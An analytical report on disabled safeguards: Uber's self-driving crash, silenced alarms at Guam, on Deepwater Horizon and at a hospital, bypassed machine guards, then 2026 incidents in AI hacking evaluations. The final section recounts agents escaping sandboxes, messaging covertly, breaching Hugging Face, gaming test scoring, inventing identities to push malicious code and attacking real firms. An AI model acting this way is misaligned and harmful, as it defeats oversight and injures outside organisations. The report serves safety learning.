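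Total mileage was easier to increase. Uber's cars had driven one million test miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. Using one operator per car helped by doubling the miles two people could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars, so the link between mileage and removing the second operator doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

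Counting interventions can make a test programme less safe by discouraging operators from taking over when something looks wrong, since every takeover makes the programme look worse. Uber acknowledged in its November 2018 safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". There is no evidence that concern about the count delayed the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone.

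Several of Business Insider's sources said the unit also paid some employees bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. One former engineer blamed all the bad behaviour on these bonuses. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had ended the practice. The multitask model implies that this kind of reward is risky, but nobody has shown that the people who suppressed the braking stood to earn a bonus.

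On March 13, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators lacked proper training, according to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. That rate is far higher than the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and incidents in about a year and a half, so Miller was probably also counting minor damage or manual driving. He recommended more than one operator per car and thought Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85% and still collect the safety data it needed, Smart Cities Dive reports. If he was right, much of the mileage exposed the public to risk without making the software safer. Uber said its internal safety review had included the information in his email.

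### Why one person watching was not enough

With the other protections gone, Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer driving slowly could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

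People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, which found that the less often a system fails, the less likely its operator is to notice a failure. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and allowed them to drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break.

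The design also gave the operator too little time. She looked up about one second before impact, shortly after the software had started its one-second delay. She began steering 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An alert at the start of the delay would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, which might still have been too late for someone who wasn't already watching. Volvo's warning would have sounded more than a second earlier.

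The engineers' argument for suppressing the braking depended on the operator paying attention. Suppose the software detects 10,000 emergencies, of which 100 are real. Suppressing its response avoids 9,900 false manoeuvres. If the operator catches 99% of the real dangers, one goes unanswered. If the operator looks away 34% of the time and misses everything that happens then, about 34 go unanswered. The engineers worried that false braking could cause harm when an operator was inattentive, but that is also when automatic braking is most needed.

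### Probable cause and blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed because it assessed risks poorly, supervised operators too little and did not guard against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

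The detailed findings say that the decisions about Volvo's braking, the delay and the second operator increased the risk, but the statement of probable cause doesn't mention them. Someone who reads only the statement could conclude that the operator's phone use was the main cause of the crash.

Visual Expert, a site on human factors, called the NTSB's conclusion "astonishing" because the agency had itself explained at length why people can't stay vigilant in such a job. The objection is fair if the probable cause is supposed to identify what a company should change. But the operator also broke a rule she knew about by playing a programme on her phone, which many operators in the same job presumably didn't do. The NTSB also states that it doesn't assign fault or legal liability.

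Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He thought the company had been complacent as well as the operator, and argued that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well. That resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, although Uber had been using single operators for only about five months.

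### What Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on December 20, 2018, again with two people in each car. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber's own software no longer delayed its response, and it would brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

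After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber limited that person to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two hours. It also set up a safety department independent of the development teams, and any employee could ask the department to suspend testing over a safety concern. The NTSB wanted federal and state regulators to review companies' plans for such tests.

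Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The simulated car recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber might have made some of its changes even without the crash, since NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the company had already planned technical and operational changes.

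Uber reported that removing the delay had caused no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance, so the software has to start braking while an object is much farther away and harder to identify. So Uber's result doesn't show that it could have done without the delay at the speeds it drove in Tempe.

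## Accident reports and surveys from other industries: silenced alarms and bypassed machine guards

Uber's engineers suppressed hard braking because the car often braked unnecessarily. Air traffic staff, oil-rig crews and nurses have had similar trouble with alarms, and investigators have documented three cases where someone silenced an alarm and people later died. Surveys and computer logs from factories, hospitals and software teams give some idea of how many bypasses are never investigated.

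### A low-altitude warning at Guam

Early on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about three nautical miles short of Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The captain had descended too early, in darkness and rain, while part of the airport's landing guidance was out of service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) minimum safe altitude warning system at Guam compared each aircraft's position and height with a terrain map, and alerted a controller by sight and sound if the aircraft was too low or soon would be. It originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers thought many of the alerts were false. In March 1993, staff at Guam prepared new settings that limited the alerts to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar, which was less than 4% of the original area and included nothing near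 the airport. The new settings went into use in February 1995.

According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), the Guam staff, the FAA's regional office and its technical center reportedly agreed to inhibit the minimum safe altitude warning until they found a better way to reduce false alerts. Nobody documented the agreement. FAA rules allowed facilities to inhibit the warning temporarily but asked for a brief written report, and after the crash the agency couldn't give investigators the specific reason for the change.

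The warning was supposed to be inhibited temporarily, but it stayed that way for two and a half years. FAA inspectors noticed this in July 1995 and listed it as an item for information, which required no follow-up. They wrote that the FAA had issued a notice to pilots, but investigators never found the notice. New software carried over the same settings in April 1996, and the inspectors' next report, a year later, didn't mention them.

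When investigators simulated the flight with the original settings, the alert came 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged this long enough for the approach controller to call the tower, which was in radio contact with the plane, and for the tower to warn the crew. But the approach controller wasn't watching the flight as he was supposed to, and he missed a silent alert that appeared on a second radar display six seconds before the crash and stayed there for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The captain also failed to react to the plane's own ground-proximity warnings. The inhibited system's alert would have been audible and come much earlier, so it had a better chance of working than the second display, the only automatic warning controllers still had near the airport.

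The NTSB mainly blamed the crew. It listed the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's training and the FAA's inhibition of the warning as contributing causes. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns".

The FAA had left the warning almost entirely off for years, but within seventeen days of the crash it had the warning fully working again, with settings adjusted to produce fewer false alerts. There were still about 18 false alerts a day, so controllers had reason to be annoyed, but the compromise was workable.

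### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas escaping from an oil well exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 of the 126 people on board. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July that he had found the general alarm "inhibited" about a year earlier. If a detector picked up fire or gas, the control panel would show it, but no alarm would sound throughout the rig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he was told that managers, from the offshore installation manager down, didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. Williams said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. He was suing Transocean, the rig's owner, when he testified.

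Transocean replied that the rig's hundreds of individual fire and gas alarms were all tested, in good condition, monitored from the bridge and "not bypassed". A person on the bridge would sound the general alarm when conditions called for it. The company told Fox News and other outlets that this arrangement was neither an oversight nor a matter of convenience, and argued that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe.

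Williams and Transocean agreed that a detector would not set off the general alarm by itself, but they disagreed about whether that was sensible. The trade site gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* defends the practice, noting that steam from a cabin shower can set off a smoke sensor and that the crew on the bridge still see the alert. Having somebody check before waking everyone on the rig is a reasonable compensating measure, provided that person knows what to do.

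The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how several gas alarms reached the bridge of Deepwater Horizon, but nobody shut down the engines, which could ignite gas. The detectors were not set up to shut down the engines automatically, and the officer on watch had no training or procedure for doing it. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors had gone off, contrary to the rig's own procedure. According to MarineLink, Transocean's internal investigation said that the general alarm was activated during the explosions and fire, which is compatible with the Coast Guard's account if somebody sounded it late.

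The Coast Guard thought an immediate engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But it acknowledged that the rig used its engines to stay in place and might have drifted without them, damaging its connection to the well. It is unclear whether an automatic general alarm would have saved any of the eleven who died. They were last seen around the drill floor and in the mud pump room, and the drilling crew already knew the well was out of control.

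Another bypass on the rig gets less attention, but there is stronger evidence that it was a deliberate shortcut. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, sat in a cabinet whose air pressure kept gas out. If the pressure dropped, the panel was supposed to lose power so that it could not ignite gas. Opening the panel's doors could trigger a needless shutdown, so the crew left the cutoff permanently bypassed. Williams testified that when he turned it back on, a supervisor told him off, saying that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the entire fleet ran that way. The Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed to the explosion.

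In September 2009, auditors working for BP, which had hired the rig, found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. A panel in the drill shack showed a fire and gas override and several faults, which the two drillers on duty didn't know about. Yet a private ship-inspection body reported no deficiencies that December. The Coast Guard had found the fire systems satisfactory in July 2009, but its investigators later said that check was apparently no more than a spot check. ProgramBusiness reported that when Transocean disputed the Coast Guard's findings in 2011, it cited the agency's own certification of the rig.

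### A heart monitor at Massachusetts General Hospital

In January 2010, an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston while his heart monitor's most urgent alarm was off. He had developed a heart block during abdominal surgery and was due to get a pacemaker the next day. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012), by three members of the hospital's staff, describes what went wrong.

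After a patient died, an engineer found that somebody had turned off his monitor's crisis alarm, three loud, high beeps for lethal heart rhythms, at the central monitoring station and had also silenced the monitor at his bedside. Staff knew the alarm had worked when he was admitted two days earlier, but the hospital couldn't determine who had turned it off or when. The chief nurse suggested that someone might have done so during another emergency, believing they had only paused it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient's death brings focus to recurring problems with critical alarms*.

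The hospital had installed the monitoring system on that unit only eight months before, and the staff believed its alarm would always sound for a lethal heart rhythm. The screens displayed a message that the alarm was off, but the nurses didn't recognize the message.

A less urgent alarm of two beeps still worked. It sounded first for low oxygen and then, for a long time, because the man's heart was slowing. The beeps were the same in both cases, so a nurse who had got used to the first alarm would have heard no change. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on hallway signs over about 20 minutes. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from hearing too many alarms, had contributed to his death.

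Kowalczyk (2010) reports in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* that within a day the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors and temporarily assigned a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms. It then set a minimum volume and added speakers. Staff began reviewing every day which patients needed monitoring, and adjusted some default settings to cut nuisance alarms. The last two changes matter because disabling the off switch alone would have left nurses with as many nuisance alarms to ignore.

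The Boston Globe's *Patient alarms often unheard, unheeded* (2011) linked more than 200 deaths in US hospitals between January 2005 and June 2010 to problems with monitor alarms. In many of these cases, staff didn't notice an alarm or didn't treat it as urgent, so the total isn't a count of deaths from switched-off alarms.

### Bypassed guards on German machines

Germany's workplace accident insurers kept finding deliberately disabled guards when they investigated injuries. Guards are typically bypassed by removing them or by bridging a switch so that the machine runs with its guard open. The insurers had no reliable estimate of how often workers disabled guards on machines that hadn't hurt anyone, as Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) explain in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. In September 2003 the insurers started a two-year project to find out, and the project team surveyed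 metalworking companies in 2004 and 2005.

People still quote the result that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or temporarily. The figure comes from people's estimates, not an inspector's count. The general questionnaire asked what percentage of devices they thought were bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily. It also asked them to estimate what share of machine accidents resulted from bypassing, and what share of companies tolerated it. These estimates could be too high, because people who work in safety may remember the worst machines best, or too low, because workers have a reason to put the guard back before a safety officer arrives.

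Workers often bypassed guards while setting up a machine, converting it for a different job or looking for a fault. These tasks may require them to watch or reach moving parts behind the guard, so machinery standards aim to make the work possible without a bypass.

IFA, the insurers' research institute, ran a new survey between late 2019 and summer 2022, and 839 people answered. The institute used trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media advertisements to recruit safety specialists from companies that use machines, so people already interested in the problem were probably more likely to respond.

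EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French organization that follows occupational risks, reports that people had tampered with the guards on more than a quarter of all machines, in some cases permanently. Management mostly tolerated the bypassing, which caused an estimated 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

The figures of 37% and about a quarter don't establish that bypassing has declined. The earlier study covered metalworking and the later one a wider range of industries, and they recruited people differently, so there may have been no decline within metalworking. The first figure is also a share of devices, while the second is a share of machines. If anything, this difference strengthens the case for a decline, because a machine with several devices counts as bypassed even if only one of them is.

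### Overridden medication alerts

Hospital software leaves a better record because it logs each time a doctor overrides an alert. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the program may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose, and the doctor can carry on anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In each study, reviewers such as pharmacists also judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

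| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Patient's old age | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

Override rates vary so widely that a single rate is hard to interpret by itself. If doctors at a hospital dismiss 90% of alerts, the doctors may be careless or the alerts may be useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* suggests that useless alerts can be a large part of the problem. Reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The study focused on drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of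 all alerts was probably higher.

Doctors are selective about which alerts they dismiss. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department where doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 64%. The rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Residents, who are still in training, overrode 64%, while senior faculty overrode 56%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff prescribe on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and found a similar rate, with 69% of 199 alerts overridden.

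Overriding alerts can do harm if it becomes automatic, even when most of the overrides are correct. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could prevent an injury.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents have shown programmers similarly frequent warnings. Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and by default it originally asked for approval each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users got tired of clicking "approve" and stopped paying close attention. Users could also turn off every prompt by starting the program with the setting "dangerously-skip-permissions". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of an alternative, acknowledges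 that some developers did this.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Even careful users would approve most prompts, because most commands are routine. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Finding out whether people are checking requires showing them dangerous commands and counting how many they stop.

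Hyrax, a company blog, gives the results of an Anthropic test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Investigators usually have to infer alarm fatigue after an accident, but here it can be seen developing over a single session. A classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions went on. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they seem to have read the plans but clicked through the individual commands.

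Anthropic then made the classifier's automatic review, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. The company had a commercial interest in this change because longer uninterrupted sessions make its models more useful. It reported that Team and Enterprise customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though people who choose auto mode may be more productive to begin with. Testers may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files, but they would have had to be far more careful to match the classifier. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through, which matters more if nobody is watching a session that lasts for hours.

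### Whose decision it was

A doctor who overrides an alert affects one order for one patient, and the next alert still appears. At Guam, a few FAA offices removed the warning for every controller and every flight near the airport, so the controller on duty that night received no alert. An organization that turns off a warning can therefore do more damage than frequent individual overrides, because it removes the chance that someone more careful or less tired will notice the warning.

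The other cases are harder to sort. Williams attributed the silent general alarm to the rig's managers, so that was an organizational decision if he was right. At Massachusetts General, someone turned off the crisis alarm, but the hospital had installed monitors that allowed this and had not made sure that nurses knew they did. In a factory, the person who tapes down a switch is usually a worker, yet the German survey suggests that management mostly tolerates it. A manager who sees the taped switch every day and leaves it there has in effect approved it, but investigators will find no signed record of that approval.

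Telling doctors or programmers to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much if more than nine in ten warnings are irrelevant. They need fewer and better warnings, or a different safeguard. Anthropic replaced a safeguard that had become less effective with repeated use, after comparing the replacement with the original on the same dangerous commands. The FAA offices removed Guam's warning without such a test or a written plan for restoring it.

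### Why bypasses last

The accident reports explain how a bypass stays in place after the reason for it has gone. No questionnaire would have revealed that new software at Guam had copied the old settings, or that a Boston nurse could look at a screen showing that the alarm was off and not take it in. But these cases were investigated because people had died, while the surveys and logs include the far larger number of bypasses that were not followed by an accident.

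Suppose German companies run a million machines and a quarter of them have a bypassed guard. If bypassing causes 10,000 injuries a year, that is one for every 25 bypassed machines, which would be a terrible safety record. Yet the people at any one of those machines would have a 96% chance of avoiding an injury from the bypass for a year, and about an 82% chance of avoiding one for five years, while the bypass saved them trouble every day. The supervisor on Deepwater Horizon apparently took five uneventful years as a reason to leave the panel alone, and Vaughan thinks NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings in the same way.

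Estimating how much more dangerous a bypassed machine is requires knowing the share of machines with a bypass and the share of accidents that bypassing causes. Suppose these are 40% and 25%. Of every 100 accidents, 25 then result from a bypass. If the other 75 are spread evenly over all machines, 30 of them also happen on bypassed machines. That makes 55 accidents on 40% of the machines and 45 on the remaining 60%, so a bypass nearly doubles the risk. If bypassing caused half of all accidents, it would more than triple the risk. In their first questionnaire, the German insurers asked for the share of accidents, but they asked how common bypassing was among protective devices, not machines, and respondents could only guess at the answers. An inspector could replace the guesses with counts by checking a random sample of machines and then every machine involved in an accident.

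After the Guam crash, the FAA rechecked the low-altitude warning at all 193 sites that had one, and found that the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, did not match a recently installed radar. It also flew aircraft past 23 sites to test the warnings. At Florence, South Carolina, these flights revealed another area where the warning was inhibited, which nobody had known about.

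## Incident reports: AI hacking tests run with safeguards off in 2026

The FAA's staff at Guam inhibited a warning because they thought it raised too many false alarms. AI companies switch off safeguards before a hacking test for a different reason: refusals make a model score below its actual hacking ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of requests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, and that a later model, Astra, refuses 91.5%. Suppose the same rates applied to a hacking benchmark on which, without refusals, Sol could solve 40% of the tasks and Astra 80%. With refusals on, Sol would score 16.4% and Astra 6.8%, so the benchmark would rank the two models in the wrong order.

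Companies also need to know a model's full hacking ability to decide how much protection it requires. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower "High" level. If OpenAI had tested Astra with refusals on, it might have rated Astra "High" too. Astra's protections would then have been designed for a weaker model, and anyone who got past its refusals would have had access to its full hacking ability.

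Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes the same case, but adds that such tests are safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained. In 2026, environments run by or for several testers failed to do that.

### Refusals and classifiers

A model may decline a hacking task because of its training, or a classifier outside the model may block the exchange. Testers can get around the model's own refusals by using what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety training and has different weights from the model customers use. Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps any caution it learned in training.

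The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents attacked real organizations even though they had their normal safety training. They ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse. In its first statement about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said its models had "reduced cyber refusals" and ran without the classifiers it uses in its products.

### OpenAI's warnings in May and June

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests AI agents (models that use computer tools to work through long jobs). Each task gives the agent a software weakness. The agent has to build a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag.

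The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package store, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the tests ran without the classifiers, the system prompt that gives models standing instructions in its products, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run. OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It used this chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and most internal coding work, but acknowledges that it did not use it on these tests.

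The first warnings came from training. On May 12 an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and replied, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By May 26 some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the store to exchange messages, as well as forbidden internet access.

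On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The technical report gives no reason for this advice. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm to the responders. They also seem to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI says its staff discovered on July 5. But the responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways the test's designers had not intended.

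The run continued until July 4, when the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. Responders then found the administrator-level compromise, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws they knew about and reported one of them to the store's manufacturer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

OpenAI had repaired the store without changing the conditions that led agents to attack it. When the tests restarted, the tasks were difficult, the same kinds of protection were missing, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its significance. However, a different team had seen agents use one in May, and the on-call staff had identified one on June 27.

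The restart probably mattered more than the June 27 advice, although the advice is the easiest decision to criticize. If responders had stopped the run in June, patched the store and started again, they would have been in the same position as on July 7. A longer stop would have helped only if somebody had used the time to find out why the agents were communicating with each other.

### The break-in and its detection

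Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, within about a day of the restart, and then set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

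On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's alert came from the agents' attacks on its own network, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

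OpenAI published two accounts on August 26, a blog post and a technical report. It wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and in the technical report that they "could have". The blog post makes the stronger admission, which the timeline supports.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer, and some of its settings allowed far more reasoning than its products do.

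Two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they too trace the trouble to impossible tasks. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task in which the specified weakness could not be exploited. ExploitGym's developers had included such tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable.

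METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI first said they broke in to obtain test solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for any of their tasks. They held back from submitting them because they expected the scoring software to check whether they had obtained the flag by the intended route. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so an agent could have submitted an illegitimate flag and passed.

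The agents' messages and reasoning support this explanation well, although the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, so the only evidence about the decisions of June 27 and July 7 comes from OpenAI.

Dropping the unsolved tasks before the run would have weakened OpenAI's test, because a task that no earlier model had solved may be the first to reveal a new ability. ExploitGym acknowledges that some tasks might be impossible. A remedy that keeps the unsolved tasks in the test is to tell agents that they may report a task as impossible, and to have a person review those reports.

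### Deliberate internet access at AISI

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Four days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began hacking tests in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' classifiers.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

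In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led agents to conclude that there was no solution within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had what they needed.

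AISI had no monitoring designed for the test, but its general security monitoring detected unusual outbound data on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Rasmussen described protections eroding as people made small changes, but in this case the protection stayed the same while the models became more dangerous.

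According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some observers thought it was obvious, so soon after the Hugging Face incident, that AISI should have kept the models off the open internet. Others objected to calling the models rogue, since the evaluators had asked them to hack. Both criticisms have some merit, but the instruction to hack doesn't explain the invented identities, because the exercise didn't require the agent to deceive anyone outside the simulation.

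### Accidental internet access at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of a total of three real organizations. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

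In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the two organizations Anthropic reached in July had not detected the attacks on them either.

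OpenAI disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional name in the test matched the site's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its customers' later disclosures concern the same scenario Anthropic had reported. Those disclosures add to the number of models that attacked a real site, but not to the number of badly built tests. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to check an environment.

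| Test | Internet access | How staff discovered the problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Closed, but agents broke through | Alert about OpenAI's own network, eight days after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face |
| AISI | Open on purpose | General security alert after three days |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Search of old transcripts, up to seven months later |

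In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It withdrew part of that judgement after its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

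Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. Either protection would probably have been enough, but the classifiers would also have blocked the legitimate hacking. Sealing the environments would not have interfered with the test, which Anthropic had designed to run offline, so the open network is the more useful cause to fix. AISI faced a harder choice, because taking its agents offline would have made them less like real attackers.

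### Protections that leave the score alone

These incidents suggest that testers should ask whether a safeguard would change a test's result before they remove it. Refusals and blocking classifiers would, so testers have good reason to remove them. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not stop the agent from solving anything. OpenAI had a reason to switch off the classifiers for measurement, but that reason did not apply to the monitoring.

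| Protection | In OpenAI's July tests | Effect on a hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Reduced | Hide ability |
| Blocking classifiers | Off | Hide ability |
| Auto-review of commands | Off | Hides ability if it blocks permitted attacks |
| Production system prompt | Replaced by a simpler one | Unknown |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running | None, unless it stops legitimate runs |
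| Sealed network | Breached | None, if the task can be solved offline |

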